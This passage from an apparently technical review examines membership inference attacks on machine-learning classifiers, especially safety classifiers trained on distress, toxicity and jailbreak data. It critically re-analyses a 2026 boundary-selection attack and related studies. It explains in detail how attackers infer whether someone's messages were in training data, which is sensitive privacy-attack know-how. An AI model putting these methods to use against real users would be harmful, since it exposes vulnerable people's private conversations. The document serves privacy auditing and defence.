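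This is probably because weak evidence adds up. Suppose an attack on single texts has an AUC of 0.55, and the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions of equal width. If the attacker averages the scores of 25 independent texts by the same user, the AUC rises to 0.74, and with 100 texts it reaches 0.90. But real texts by one person are not independent. If someone writes very plainly, the classifier will label all their texts with high confidence, whether or not it trained on them, and averaging does not remove that error. The spam-filter attack, which combines its evidence differently, gained only 14 percentage points from a hundredfold increase in text when the emails trained only the embedding.

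A person in a long crisis may contribute dozens of conversations to a safety classifier's training data. A developer who tests for leaks one message at a time could find almost none and still expose that person to anyone who has the whole chat history.

### Distance as a substitute for confidence

Choquette-Choo and colleagues developed a more general label-only attack, which tests single examples. It rests on the idea that a confident verdict is harder to overturn. For a linear classifier with two labels, this is exact:

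distance to the boundary = φ(p) / ‖w‖

Here p is the probability of the verdict, φ is the logit transform that LiRA uses, and ‖w‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector. The boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. For the same ‖w‖, a message with a probability of 0.97 lies 2.4 times as far from the boundary as one with a probability of 0.81. An attacker who can measure the distance has in effect recovered the score. Neural networks are not linear, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold roughly for them too.

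They measured the distance in two ways. The first method starts from an input with a different verdict and moves it along the boundary, as close to the candidate as possible. The second adds random noise to many copies of the candidate and counts how many keep their label. The table compares the results with an attack that sees scores and with the rule of guessing "member" whenever the classifier is right. The label-only figures come from the first method for the CIFAR-100 images and from the noise method for the other datasets.

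| Dataset | Guess "member" if label is right | Attack with scores | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

On the first three datasets, the attacker lost little or nothing by not seeing the scores. Because the label-only attack doesn't use the scores, defences that blur them but leave the verdicts unchanged had almost no effect on it.

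The income task is the most relevant to safety classifiers because it has two classes. On this task, measuring the distance added nothing to the simple rule, and seeing the scores added only 1.2 points. The simple rule's 58.7% implies that the model was about 17 points more accurate on its training data than on new data, so it had overfitted considerably. The verdicts already contained most of what these attacks could learn about membership, so hiding the scores would have helped an operator very little. These results come from one dataset and a score attack without LiRA's correction for difficulty, so a stronger attack might have gained more from the scores.

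### The price of each accusation

Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the best score-based attack on CIFAR-10. At the commercial price they quote, ten cents per thousand queries, this costs about 25 cents per image. With fewer than 100 queries per image, they still beat the simple rule by 4 percentage points. They doubt that query limits would stop an attacker, because an attacker can open many accounts. At the same price, the 10,100 spam-filter queries would cost about a dollar, and the shadow models would probably cost more.

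Later methods need fewer queries. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one, and *LoMime* (2026) describes another, in which the attacker uses the target's verdicts to train a copy of it, then tests every candidate on the copy. On shopping, location and hospital records, making the copy took about as many queries as directly testing 1% of the training examples. Membership inference accuracy on the copy was within about one percentage point of accuracy on the original.

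False positives have been a bigger problem than cost. Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that their attacks identified nearly all the members, so an accuracy of 88.0% on CIFAR-100 means that the attack also misclassified roughly a quarter of the non-members as members. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found existing label-only attacks ineffective at low false-positive rates. Its own attack does much better, but only because the attacker also plants examples in the training data.

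*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) traces the false accusations to the use of one distance threshold for every candidate, even though some examples are easy for any model. Its attacker trains several substitute models on similar data and alters the candidate image just enough to fool those that never trained on it. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target once and, if the label is still right, concludes that the target trained on the original. The substitute models correct for difficulty, as reference models do in LiRA. The table gives the highest precision each attack reached on CIFAR-10 while finding more than 1% of the members.

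| Attack | Queries per image | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted or rotated copies | about 10 | 69.2% |
| Random noise | about 700 | 61.3% |
| Search along the boundary | about 6,000 | 64.5% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

So hiding a classifier's scores does not stop an attacker from confidently inferring that an example was in the training data, at least for images and when the attacker has suitable data and can train substitute models.

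### Why sentences are harder to alter than images

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and can make the change as large or small as the measurement requires. The smallest change to a sentence is usually a character or a word. Removing "not" from "I'm not going to hurt myself" changes the correct label, while replacing "going to" with "gonna" may change nothing. The number of altered words is therefore a coarse measure of distance, and two messages with very different scores may both change label after one word is altered. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest that their attack could work on language, but tested it only on images and tables. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) adds that the size of language models makes it difficult to craft the altered inputs needed to measure distance.

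In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three label-only attacks on Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. They swapped neighbouring words, replaced words, or translated a text into another language and back, then checked how well the model could still continue the text. The three methods had average AUCs of 0.54 or 0.55, while the loss attack, which uses the model's probabilities, reached 0.70. They attribute the weak results to the coarseness of the changes and to pre-training, in which a model sees each text only once or a few times. By their account, the same approach is highly effective at identifying fine-tuning data. Guard models are also fine-tuned, so the weak results on Pythia should not give their developers much reassurance.

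He and colleagues then built an attack that recovers most of the missing information. They give the model the beginning of a text, look at the next word it writes and measure how close it is in meaning to the real next word. If the text says "We all love" and the model writes "like" after "We all", the model probably gave "love" a high probability too. Repeating this at every word raised the average AUC to 0.67. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, give a language model a few clues about a person, ask it about them and infer from its answers whether its training data covered that person. Their AUC was as high as 0.97. They also describe an attack by Lu and colleagues on fine-tuned language models, one version of which compares the meanings of generated texts instead of using probabilities.

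Researchers call all of these attacks label-only, but the "label" is text that the model writes, which carries far more information than a filter's verdict. An attacker can use the fact that "like" is closer in meaning to "love" than "hate" is, but can't make such a comparison when the only outputs are "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker who sees only a guard model's verdict would have to go back to altering the message until the verdict changes, or to combining evidence from many messages by one person, as the attack on the spam filter did.

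## The 2026 experiment on toxicity, jailbreak and distress classifiers

Hughes and colleagues published their attack on safety classifiers in May 2026, with support from an OpenAI grant programme on mental health and AI. Unlike the attacker in the spam-filter study, their attacker has score access. They predicted that such an attacker could most easily identify the training examples that a classifier normally gets wrong, and built an attack that tests only those.

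### Two classifiers and a selector

The researchers trained their classifiers in pairs. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same language model and used the same settings, but they trained on different examples from the same source. To attack one, the attacker uses the other as the reference model and computes the calibrated loss:

score = log(target's p) − log(reference's p)

where p is again the probability of the text's true label. Hughes and colleagues then swapped the two classifiers' roles and averaged the results.

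The new step, boundary selection, comes before the scoring. The attacker trains a third classifier on texts that neither of the other two trained on, and uses it to compute the probability of each candidate's true label. For each label, the attacker keeps the *n* candidates with the lowest probability. Suppose the third classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.98 for the soup recipe request, which is labeled "safe", and 0.15 for "lol I'm so done with everything", which is labeled "unsafe". The attacker drops the recipe request and tests the "so done" message.

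The target's confidence in such a label suggests memorisation only if the third classifier, which picks out the hard examples, is independent of the target. If the attacker used the target to pick them, the choice would already depend on what the target had memorised.

The selection ran separately on members and non-members. The appendix gives *n* as 20 for one experiment and states that this matches the protocol elsewhere in the paper. With two labels, that leaves 40 members and 40 non-members. Each false positive therefore adds 2.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate, and an AUC of around 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

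### What the classifiers trained on

The table shows the four kinds of classifier. Half of the examples in each were "safe" and half "unsafe".

| Classifier | "Unsafe" texts | "Safe" texts | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | BeaverTails prompts | BeaverTails prompts | 2,000 |
| Multi-turn | Jailbreaks and toxic dialogues from X-Guard-Train | WildChat conversations | 2,000 |
| Multi-conversation | Emotional-support dialogues from ESConv, therapy transcripts from Psychotherapy Eval | Several WildChat conversations by one user | 800 |
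| Pooled | All of the above | All of the above | 5,000 |

BeaverTails is a public collection of questions that people wrote to provoke a chatbot, with answers and safety labels. Jailbreaks are attempts to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. WildChat contains logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The multi-conversation classifier is meant to detect distress.

The distress classifier's data came from ESConv dialogues, which crowd workers produced, and therapy transcripts from a project on automated testing of AI for mental-health support. None of it came from a patient's chat history. Most of the people in this study who were using a chatbot for their own purposes appear in the "safe" examples. The stated splits for the distress classifier add up to 3,100 examples, but the paper's count for that dataset is 2,558, so some splits must have been smaller than stated.

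Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned four language models: Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion. They trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices that correct some of them. At the size used here, the correction to a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix has 256,000 adjustable numbers instead of 4 million. Developers like LoRA because it uses fewer computing resources, and many expected it to reduce memorisation.

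### The reference had trained on the non-members

The study uses the target's training examples as members and the reference model's training examples as non-members, which affects nearly every figure it reports. The reference has therefore memorised some of the non-members, which lowers their scores. For example, a classifier might give a hard message's label a probability of 0.70 if it trained on the message and 0.30 if it did not.

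| | Target's p | Reference's p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Non-member in the experiment | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.85 |
| Message that neither classifier trained on | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The experiment measures the gap between the first two rows, which is 1.70. But an attacker who wants to know whether a stranger's message was in the training data has to distinguish the first row from the third, and that gap is half as large.

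In this set-up, an attacker can beat guessing without querying the target. Ranking the candidates by the reference model's loss alone gives exactly the same AUC as the ordinary loss attack when averaged over the two directions. This AUC is 0.70 for the 1-billion-weight model with full fine-tuning on BeaverTails.

The size of the exaggeration depends on how the scores vary. If they are normally distributed with equal variance, halving the gap lowers an AUC of 0.87 to 0.71 and one of 0.66 to 0.58. These rough conversions suggest that the leak is real but much smaller than the published figures. Hughes and colleagues could have avoided the problem by drawing non-members from their held-out evaluation split, since neither classifier trained on it.

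### Leakage without boundary selection

The next table shows the range of results across the four models when the attacker tests all the candidates. The true-positive rates are at a 5% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 5% of members.

| Classifier | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: members found | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 0.54–0.66 | 9–17% | 0.70–0.87 | 33–49% |
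| Multi-turn | 0.57–0.59 | 11–13% | 0.51–0.58 | 1–12% |
| Multi-conversation | 0.53–0.66 | 7–19% | 0.53–0.61 | 7–15% |
| Pooled | 0.56–0.62 | 9–14% | 0.65–0.74 | 20–30% |

The single-turn classifiers with full fine-tuning leak the most. At a detection rate of 49%, the attacker identifies about 980 of the 2,000 training prompts and wrongly flags 100 of 2,000 other prompts, without specially choosing targets. A company that fully fine-tuned a classifier on 2,000 short messages from its users might expose a large share of them, even if the true rate is well below 49%.

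The loss attack had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 on every LoRA classifier. A developer who audited those classifiers with the loss attack would have concluded that they leaked nothing.

Hughes and colleagues write that LoRA classifiers are less vulnerable than fully fine-tuned ones when the attacker tests everything. Their table supports this for the single-turn and pooled classifiers but shows the opposite for the Llama models on multi-turn dialogues, where AUCs were 0.57 to 0.59 under LoRA and 0.51 to 0.52 under full fine-tuning. On several conversations by one user, LoRA classifiers also leaked at least as much as fully fine-tuned ones.

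The figures for multi-turn classifiers are probably low because the task is too easy. A jailbreak attempt from one dataset looks very different from an everyday WildChat request, so a fully fine-tuned classifier can learn to be almost certain about nearly every text, including texts it did not train on. The target and the reference then give almost identical probabilities, and the score contains little information about membership. A company's real data would be harder to separate, because its "safe" and "unsafe" conversations come from the same users. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that longer inputs are less vulnerable to the attack.

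### Leakage from the hardest examples

Hughes and colleagues report that the AUC rose with boundary selection for every model, training method and dataset. They give the increases mainly by label.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, "safe" examples | +0.12 to +0.16 | +0.02 to +0.13 |
| Separate classifiers, "unsafe" examples | +0.04 to +0.08 | +0.08 to +0.18 |
| Pooled classifier, "safe" examples | +0.04 to +0.16 | up to +0.22 |
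| Pooled classifier, "unsafe" examples | +0.02 to +0.06 | up to +0.15 |

The attack's AUC exceeded 0.75 for "unsafe" examples in the distress classifier and came close to 0.80 in several cases for the pooled classifier with full fine-tuning. Pooling, which is closer to how companies build such classifiers, reduced leakage only under LoRA.

Each of these AUCs is based on about 20 members and 20 non-members, so an increase of 0.04 or 0.08 in any one case could easily be chance. The consistency across models and datasets is better evidence, as is another analysis in which Hughes and colleagues divided the examples into ten groups by how probable their true label was. For all four models, the AUC was highest in the group with the least probable labels and fell steadily towards chance in the group with the most probable ones.

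The figures for the single-turn classifier after selection are probably those in an appendix table that compares different sizes of LoRA's matrices. In that table, the AUCs under LoRA are 0.76 for the smallest Llama and 0.80 for the 8-billion-weight Llama, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 without selection. Under full fine-tuning, the AUC is 0.91 for both, compared with 0.87 and 0.86 without selection. The paper does not explain why these figures differ from those in its main table, but the differences are about as large as the reported effect of boundary selection.

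If that reading is right, selection narrows the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning but does not close it, although Hughes and colleagues say it does. Using smaller LoRA matrices helped little. Cutting their rank (their shorter dimension) to an eighth lowered the smaller model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.75.

What an attacker learns also depends on the example's label. Under LoRA, selection improved the attack most on "safe" examples. Identifying one of these tells the attacker that someone or something judged the conversation harmless, even though it looks like something most classifiers would flag. Only the "unsafe" examples would reveal that a person was in distress, and they were harder to identify under LoRA.

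### Controversial topics and hate speech

BeaverTails sorts harmful examples into 14 categories, and Hughes and colleagues compared how much membership information each category leaked after boundary selection. "Controversial topics" had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.73 across the four models, and "hate speech" reached 0.74 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. On that model, "financial crime", "drug abuse" and "privacy violation" had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.69.

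They conclude that categories that require subjective judgement can leak more. This is plausible, because people agree more readily on whether a request for help with tax fraud is harmful than on whether a political remark is. But the two ranges overlap, and the groups must be small, since twenty "unsafe" members spread over 14 categories would leave one or two in each. Averaging over several classifiers helps, but the ranking of categories is still the study's least certain result.

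If it holds, it creates a privacy problem, because the categories where annotators disagree most include political opinions and remarks about ethnic or religious groups. People may have good reason not to want their messages on those subjects traced.

### Posts about depression

Hughes and colleagues also tested a classifier that screens for depression. They took 8,000 Reddit posts, half from a depression forum and half from forums about obsessive-compulsive disorder, attention-deficit disorder, post-traumatic stress and Asperger's syndrome. They used LoRA to train the two smaller Llama models, on 2,000 posts each, to predict whether a post came from the depression forum.

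| Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 1.0% | 4.7–5.4% |
| With reference model | 0.61–0.65 | 4.9–7.7% | 14.0–16.5% |
| With reference model and boundary selection | 0.87 | 31.3–37.5% | 37.5% |

The rise in AUC from 0.65 to 0.87 is too large to be due to the small sample. With 40 members and 40 non-members, an AUC of 0.87 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08. The true-positive rates in the last row are much less certain, because 37.5% of 40 members is only 15 of the 2,000 posts on which the classifier trained.

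With only 40 non-members, the attack can meet the 1% false-positive limit in that row only by making no false alarms. An attack with a true false-positive rate of 7% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none, so the result doesn't establish that the true rate is 1%. Hughes and colleagues write that an attacker could confirm "with high confidence" that a particular post was in the training data, but this sample is too small to support that claim.

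Boundary selection also identifies far fewer members in total. On the larger model, the attack without selection identified 7.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, or about 154 posts, with about 20 false alarms among 2,000 non-members. It flagged members at 7.7 times the rate of non-members. For the boundary attack at a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio was 7.5 (37.5% to 5%). An attacker who set a stricter threshold without boundary selection would therefore have evidence of about the same strength against ten times as many posts.

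Selection is more useful to an attacker who can make only a few queries, or who wants to know in advance which texts are worth testing. Developers can also use it to quickly find the training examples that most need protection. All these figures are for equal numbers of members and non-members.

The posts were already public, and anyone could see which forum each had appeared in. An attacker who infers membership learns only that a particular developer used a particular post. The same result on private messages to a therapist would be more serious, because the label could come from a clinician's judgement.

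### Copied examples

Companies often have few examples of people in crisis and many of ordinary conversation. A common remedy is to repeat the rare examples in the training set so that the classifier does not learn to ignore them. Hughes and colleagues tested this with the two smaller Llama models, under both training methods, by copying training texts to two or four times their original number.

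Outside the boundary set, the AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. For boundary examples, it rose by an average of 0.11 with two copies of each text and 0.14 with four, reaching a maximum of 0.955. Training made up to three passes over the data, so a text with four copies could affect the weights 12 times. A classifier learns little more about a typical message from its twelfth exposure than from its third, because it already predicts the label well, but each exposure to a message whose label it keeps getting wrong pushes it further towards memorising that message.

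The value of 0.955 has the same bias as the others, since copying makes both the target and the reference memorise more. Under the assumptions used above, it corresponds to about 0.80. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and earlier research on language models found that removing duplicates reduces privacy risks. Rewording the copies instead of repeating them exactly lowered the AUC.

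The people most affected are those whose messages a developer has reason to duplicate in the training set. A developer with 50 examples of veiled suicidal thoughts and 50,000 other examples will duplicate the 50. An audit of the whole training set could miss the harm entirely, because the attack's average AUC barely changes.

### Where the 19% comes from

According to the abstract, an attacker with a 5% false-positive rate can recover 19% of the conversations that a classifier flagged as showing distress, 3.5 times as many as the best existing attacks find alone. Judging by the paper's tables, boundary selection does not seem to account for the difference.

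The appendix table of results *without* boundary selection lists a rate of 18.9% for the 3-billion-weight Llama trained with LoRA on the distress data. Dividing 19% by 3.5 gives 5.4%, which is lower than the rate for any attack with a reference model on a distress classifier in that table (6.7% to 18.9%). But 5.4% is about what the loss attack finds, since its AUC on these classifiers was close to 0.5. On one of the depression classifiers, it found exactly 5.4%.

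The headline probably compares an attack that uses a reference model with one that does not, and does not involve boundary selection. Watson and colleagues had shown the advantage of a reference model in 2021. Boundary selection may also have given 19%, or seven or eight of the 40 selected members, in which case it added nothing to the 18.9% that the attacker could find without it. Hughes and colleagues repeat both figures in the abstract of a revised version.

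The 18.9% rate covers all 800 training examples, half of which were ordinary WildChat conversations. The attack correctly identified about 151 of these members and wrongly flagged 40 of 800 non-members. The table does not divide the 151 by label, so the rate cannot be read as the share of distressed users identified. If we also halve the gap between members and non-members, as above, the rate drops to about 10%, which is twice what guessing would achieve.

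### What earlier work had found about hard examples

The approach Hughes and colleagues took is more accurately described as applying a known result to a new kind of classifier. They present it as a reversal of convention, under which attacks look for examples that a classifier handles with high confidence.

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reported that membership is very hard to infer for examples that a model classifies correctly, which are the majority. Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA around the fact that membership is much easier to infer for some examples than for others. *Canary in a Coalmine* (2022) summarises later work in which examples from the tails of the data were the most exposed. Removing them did not solve the problem, because other examples then became the most exposed.

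Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, studied which training images remain vulnerable to membership inference when a classifier generalises well. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with strong regularisation to 92% test accuracy, then examined the training images that an attack could identify at a 1% false-positive rate. Most lay at the edges of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net and a bird that was a speck in a blue sky. The pixels that determined the model's predictions for these images often belonged to irrelevant details like the net.

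In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) recommend measuring leakage on the most vulnerable examples, because an average over the whole dataset can miss a severe leak that affects one person. They imagine a system that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data, and nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, yet in a test on 50,000 people the attacker's true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the system passes. They also found that earlier tests of five defences had underestimated leakage by a factor of about ten.

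Boundary selection follows the same principle, and it also lets an attacker or auditor identify the vulnerable texts without training dozens of shadow models or using the target model. Nobody had shown this on safety classifiers before 2026.

### Disputed and mistaken labels

Researchers who want to measure the worst possible leak often mislabel some training examples on purpose. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* flips the labels of all 500 test examples for this reason. Boundary selection picks the texts to whose recorded label an independent classifier assigns the lowest probability, and a text can meet that criterion because its label is wrong. Some of what Hughes and colleagues attribute to ambiguity may therefore be labeling error.

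The BeaverTails data makes this quite likely. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), annotators labeled each question and its answer together, so a harmful question with a harmless answer counts as safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) identifies this as a major reason why guard models disagree with the dataset's labels. But the single-turn classifiers received only the question. One of the "safe" examples in the paper by Hughes and colleagues is a request for help finding a chief executive's phone number and address. The chatbot's answer was presumably harmless, but no classifier could be expected to predict that label without seeing it.

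The same question can also appear many times. The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labels for 16,851 different questions, or about 20 per question. Each question has several answers, and *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) notes that different annotators' labels of the same question-answer pair are separate entries. Some questions have both safe and unsafe answers. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes a training set made up only of such questions.

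Ji and colleagues report that two annotators of the same pair agreed on the label 81.68% of the time. If each annotator departs from the consensus independently and equally often, about one label in ten goes against it. A training set with 1,000 "safe" and 1,000 "unsafe" questions would then contain around 100 such labels in each class, and the missing answers would add more. Boundary selection takes only 20 questions from each class, so questions with these labels could fill the whole boundary set several times over.

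Repeated questions could distort the attack in another way. Hughes and colleagues say that their splits do not overlap, but they do not say whether they removed repeated questions or only repeated entries. If they drew entries at random from the larger release, about 11% of the questions in one classifier's training set would also be in the other's, some with the opposite label. In those cases the target would have learned "unsafe" and the reference "safe", which would raise the score far above what memorisation by the target alone could produce.

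Hughes and colleagues compared boundary examples with others using three numerical representations of their content, and found no significant evidence that the boundary examples were outliers. This fits the idea that boundary examples are ordinary questions with surprising labels, unlike the odd photographs that Khalil and colleagues describe. However, the test used so few texts that it could easily have missed a real difference.

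Annotators' mistakes explain less of the results for the other classifiers. In the distress data, each text's label depended on its source dataset, so no annotator could get it wrong in the same way, yet the AUC for "unsafe" examples still exceeded 0.75. In the depression test, the label was the forum where the post appeared. Someone with post-traumatic stress may well write a post that reads like one from the depression forum, and a classifier can only get its label right by memorising it. The label records the forum correctly but is a poor guide to the writer's condition. Having people relabel the selected texts without seeing the original labels would show how much of the effect comes from error.

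The leak would still be harmful if the labels were mistaken. Companies also mislabel messages, and the people who wrote them are as exposed as anyone else. But the mistakes would change what the attacker learns. Suppose someone writes "this exam is going to kill me" and an annotator marks it as a sign of suicidal intent. An attacker who finds that the message was a training example with that label has correctly discovered what the company recorded, but may draw a false conclusion about the writer. The attacker also has to guess the mistaken label, or test the message with both labels and accept more false alarms.

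### Small classifiers in a laboratory

Hughes and colleagues attacked only classifiers they had trained themselves, not deployed commercial systems. They list several other limits. They used two model families, with at most 12 billion weights, and training sets of at most 5,000 examples. A company may train on hundreds or thousands of times as many examples, which would probably weaken the attack, going by Bai and colleagues' results on image classifiers. Commercial systems may also round their scores or return only a verdict.

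The attacker in these experiments was unusually well equipped, with a reference model that differed from the target only in its training examples. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a published guard model such as Llama Guard instead, but did not test one.

Settling most of the open questions about the figures would take little computing. The full set of experiments reportedly took about 31 hours on a single high-end processor, and the quickest classifier reportedly took eight minutes to train. A repeat with non-members that neither classifier had trained on, and with a boundary set of several hundred texts instead of 40, would show how much of the leak remains.

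## The attack when the attacker knows less

Hughes and colleagues gave their attacker advantages that an outsider would rarely have. Half of the candidates were members, the threshold for labelling a candidate as a member depended on knowing which ones were, and the reference model was trained on the same kind of data as the target. Two recent studies remove such advantages. In one, the attacker faces a carefully trained classifier, has to guess the threshold and knows that few candidates are members. In the other, the attacker has no examples of the kind of content in question.

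### When few candidates are members

An attack's true-positive and false-positive rates do not depend on how common members are among the candidates, but its precision does:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of candidates that are members, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. The table applies the formula to 10,000 candidate conversations with T at 19% and F at 5%, the headline rates for the distress classifier.

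| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 950 | 250 | 79% |
| 1,000 (a tenth) | 190 | 450 | 30% |
| 100 (a hundredth) | 19 | 495 | 4% |

A flag from this attack multiplies the odds of membership by T/F, or 3.8. Even odds become 3.8 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 3.8 to 99. Correcting for the experiment's choice of non-members probably brings the true-positive rate closer to 10%. At 10%, the multiplier would be 2 and the three precisions would drop to 67%, 18% and 2%.

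If one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attacker needs a multiplier of 891 for nine in ten of the candidates it flags to be members. An attack that finds 19% of members reaches that multiplier only if it wrongly flags no more than about two in 10,000 non-members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier attacks failed when members were rare. They also built an attack that still reached high precision, by checking both the loss on an example and whether small changes to the example would raise that loss. An attacker can therefore sometimes identify rare members with confidence, but needs a multiplier far above 3.8.

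The right value of π depends on what the attacker already knows. Choquette-Choo and colleagues defend the usual even split with the example of an attacker who knows that a patient took part in one of two medical studies, but not which. An abusive partner may know that someone confided in a small mental-health app that trains on most of the conversations it flags. For a stranger testing conversations from a chatbot with millions of users, π would be far below 1%. The same attack is therefore much more dangerous when someone close to the victim carries it out.

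### LiRA against well-trained classifiers

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues re-ran LiRA with 256 shadow models, the same number Carlini and colleagues used for most of their tests. They attacked classifiers of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), traffic signs (GTSRB) and shopping records (Purchase-100). Each of the 256 models was the target in turn, with the others as shadow models.

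They compared three training recipes. The original recipe copied the one Carlini and colleagues had attacked. The improved recipe added standard measures against overfitting: dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), a stronger penalty on large weights and, for images, additional random alterations to the training pictures. The pre-trained recipe kept these measures but started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of members that LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

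| Dataset | Original | Improved | Improved and pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | 0.3% | not tested | 0.1% |
| Shopping records | 4.5% | 0.8% | not tested |

This protection caused little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the improved recipe and to 97.0% with pre-training. The improved recipe alone lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and by nearly two on shopping records.

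The table slightly exaggerates the drop on CIFAR-10 because it shows the version of LiRA that estimates a separate variance for each example. That version worked best against the original classifiers but not against the better-trained ones, where a competent attacker would use one variance for all examples. With that change, LiRA found 3.5% of members under the improved recipe and 0.8% with pre-training.

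Jebreel and colleagues then required the attacker to set the threshold without using the target's training data. The attacker finds the threshold that gives the desired false-positive rate on each shadow model, then applies the median threshold to the target. The next table shows LiRA's precision on CIFAR-10 with a desired false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training recipe | Half are members | A tenth are members | A hundredth are members |
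|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| Improved | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| Improved and pre-trained | 84% | 37% | 5% |

At this false-positive rate, nearly all of the loss of precision comes from a weaker attack and rarer members. The researchers attribute much of it to thresholds that transfer badly from the shadow models to the target, but this accounts for very little. If we apply the precision formula to the rates they measured with thresholds set on the target itself, and assume that a tenth of candidates are members, we get about 75% for the improved recipe and 37% with pre-training. The shadow-model thresholds gave 73% and 37%. Under the improved recipe, the false-positive rate averaged 0.19% with a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points, so the shadow-model thresholds did fail badly on a few targets.

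The gap in precision between the two kinds of threshold is much larger at the stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%, which the main results use. When 1% of candidates are members, precision under the improved recipe drops from 100% with thresholds set on the target to 67% with thresholds set on shadow models. But each target had only about 25,000 non-members, so a rate of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false accusations per target. A threshold set on the target must therefore produce none, which makes its precision 100% automatically. A single false accusation would lower precision to about 36%, because the attack found only about 56 of the 25,000 members. The 67% is thus an average over some targets with no false accusations and others with one or more.

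### Whether the same examples leak again

A developer who runs LiRA before release may want a list of the training examples that most need protection. Jebreel and colleagues tested whether this list would stay the same if the developer reran the whole procedure. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times under the improved recipe, changing only the random choices in training and in splitting the data. An image went on a run's list if LiRA identified it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it, at the 0.001% threshold.

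Over the 12 runs, 4,833 of the 50,000 images appeared on at least one list, but only 367 of those (7.6%) appeared on all 12. When the researchers also varied the network's design and other training settings, the overlap fell to 2.5%. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes a similar problem with another attack, in which three copies trained on the same data with different random seeds identified largely different sets of members.

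The 7.6% figure makes LiRA look more erratic than it is, because appearing on all 12 lists is a demanding test. Any two runs agreed on about half of the images that appeared on either list. If every vulnerable image had a two-in-three chance of appearing on each list, two runs would agree on half of the images, but all 12 would agree on less than 1%.

Ranking the images worked better than listing those above a threshold. The researchers ranked each image by the difference between LiRA's typical score on models that had trained on it and LiRA's typical score on models that had not. The correlation between two runs' rankings averaged 0.83. Of the top 500 images in one run, 330 were also in the top 500 of another. Of the images that dropped out, about 70% were still in the top 3% and 90% in the top 6%.

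A ranking also wastes less effort. To include about 368 images that every run agreed on, the developer would have to protect 2,280 images using the combined rankings, or 4,833 using the threshold lists. This is expected, since the ranking uses the median over many models, whereas one unusual model is enough to put an image on a list. But such a ranking is mainly useful to developers, because an outsider sees only one target and has to decide about each candidate from that target's output.

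The instability does not protect people whose data is in a deployed model. As Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge, a released model is fixed and retains whatever it has memorised. Retraining may make things worse. If a company releases a new version every month, trained on the same conversations, each version may expose some people whom the previous ones did not, and anyone who saved the earlier outputs can still use them.

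### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Jebreel and colleagues tested no text classifiers, and they warn that scarce data and unequal classes can bring the leak back. Safety data often has both problems. Some of their protections also have no direct equivalent for text. In separate CIFAR-10 tests, LiRA found 8.5% of members when the training images were only shifted and flipped, and 0.8% with a full set of alterations. Many of these alterations, such as rotating a picture or pasting part of one picture into another, make no sense for a message.

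Developers of text classifiers can still use dropout and weight penalties. In the same tests, dropout of 25% reduced the share of members found from 5.9% to 2.2%, and a tenfold increase in the weight penalty reduced it to 1.4%. Each lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. A further tenfold increase in the penalty reduced accuracy to 19%.

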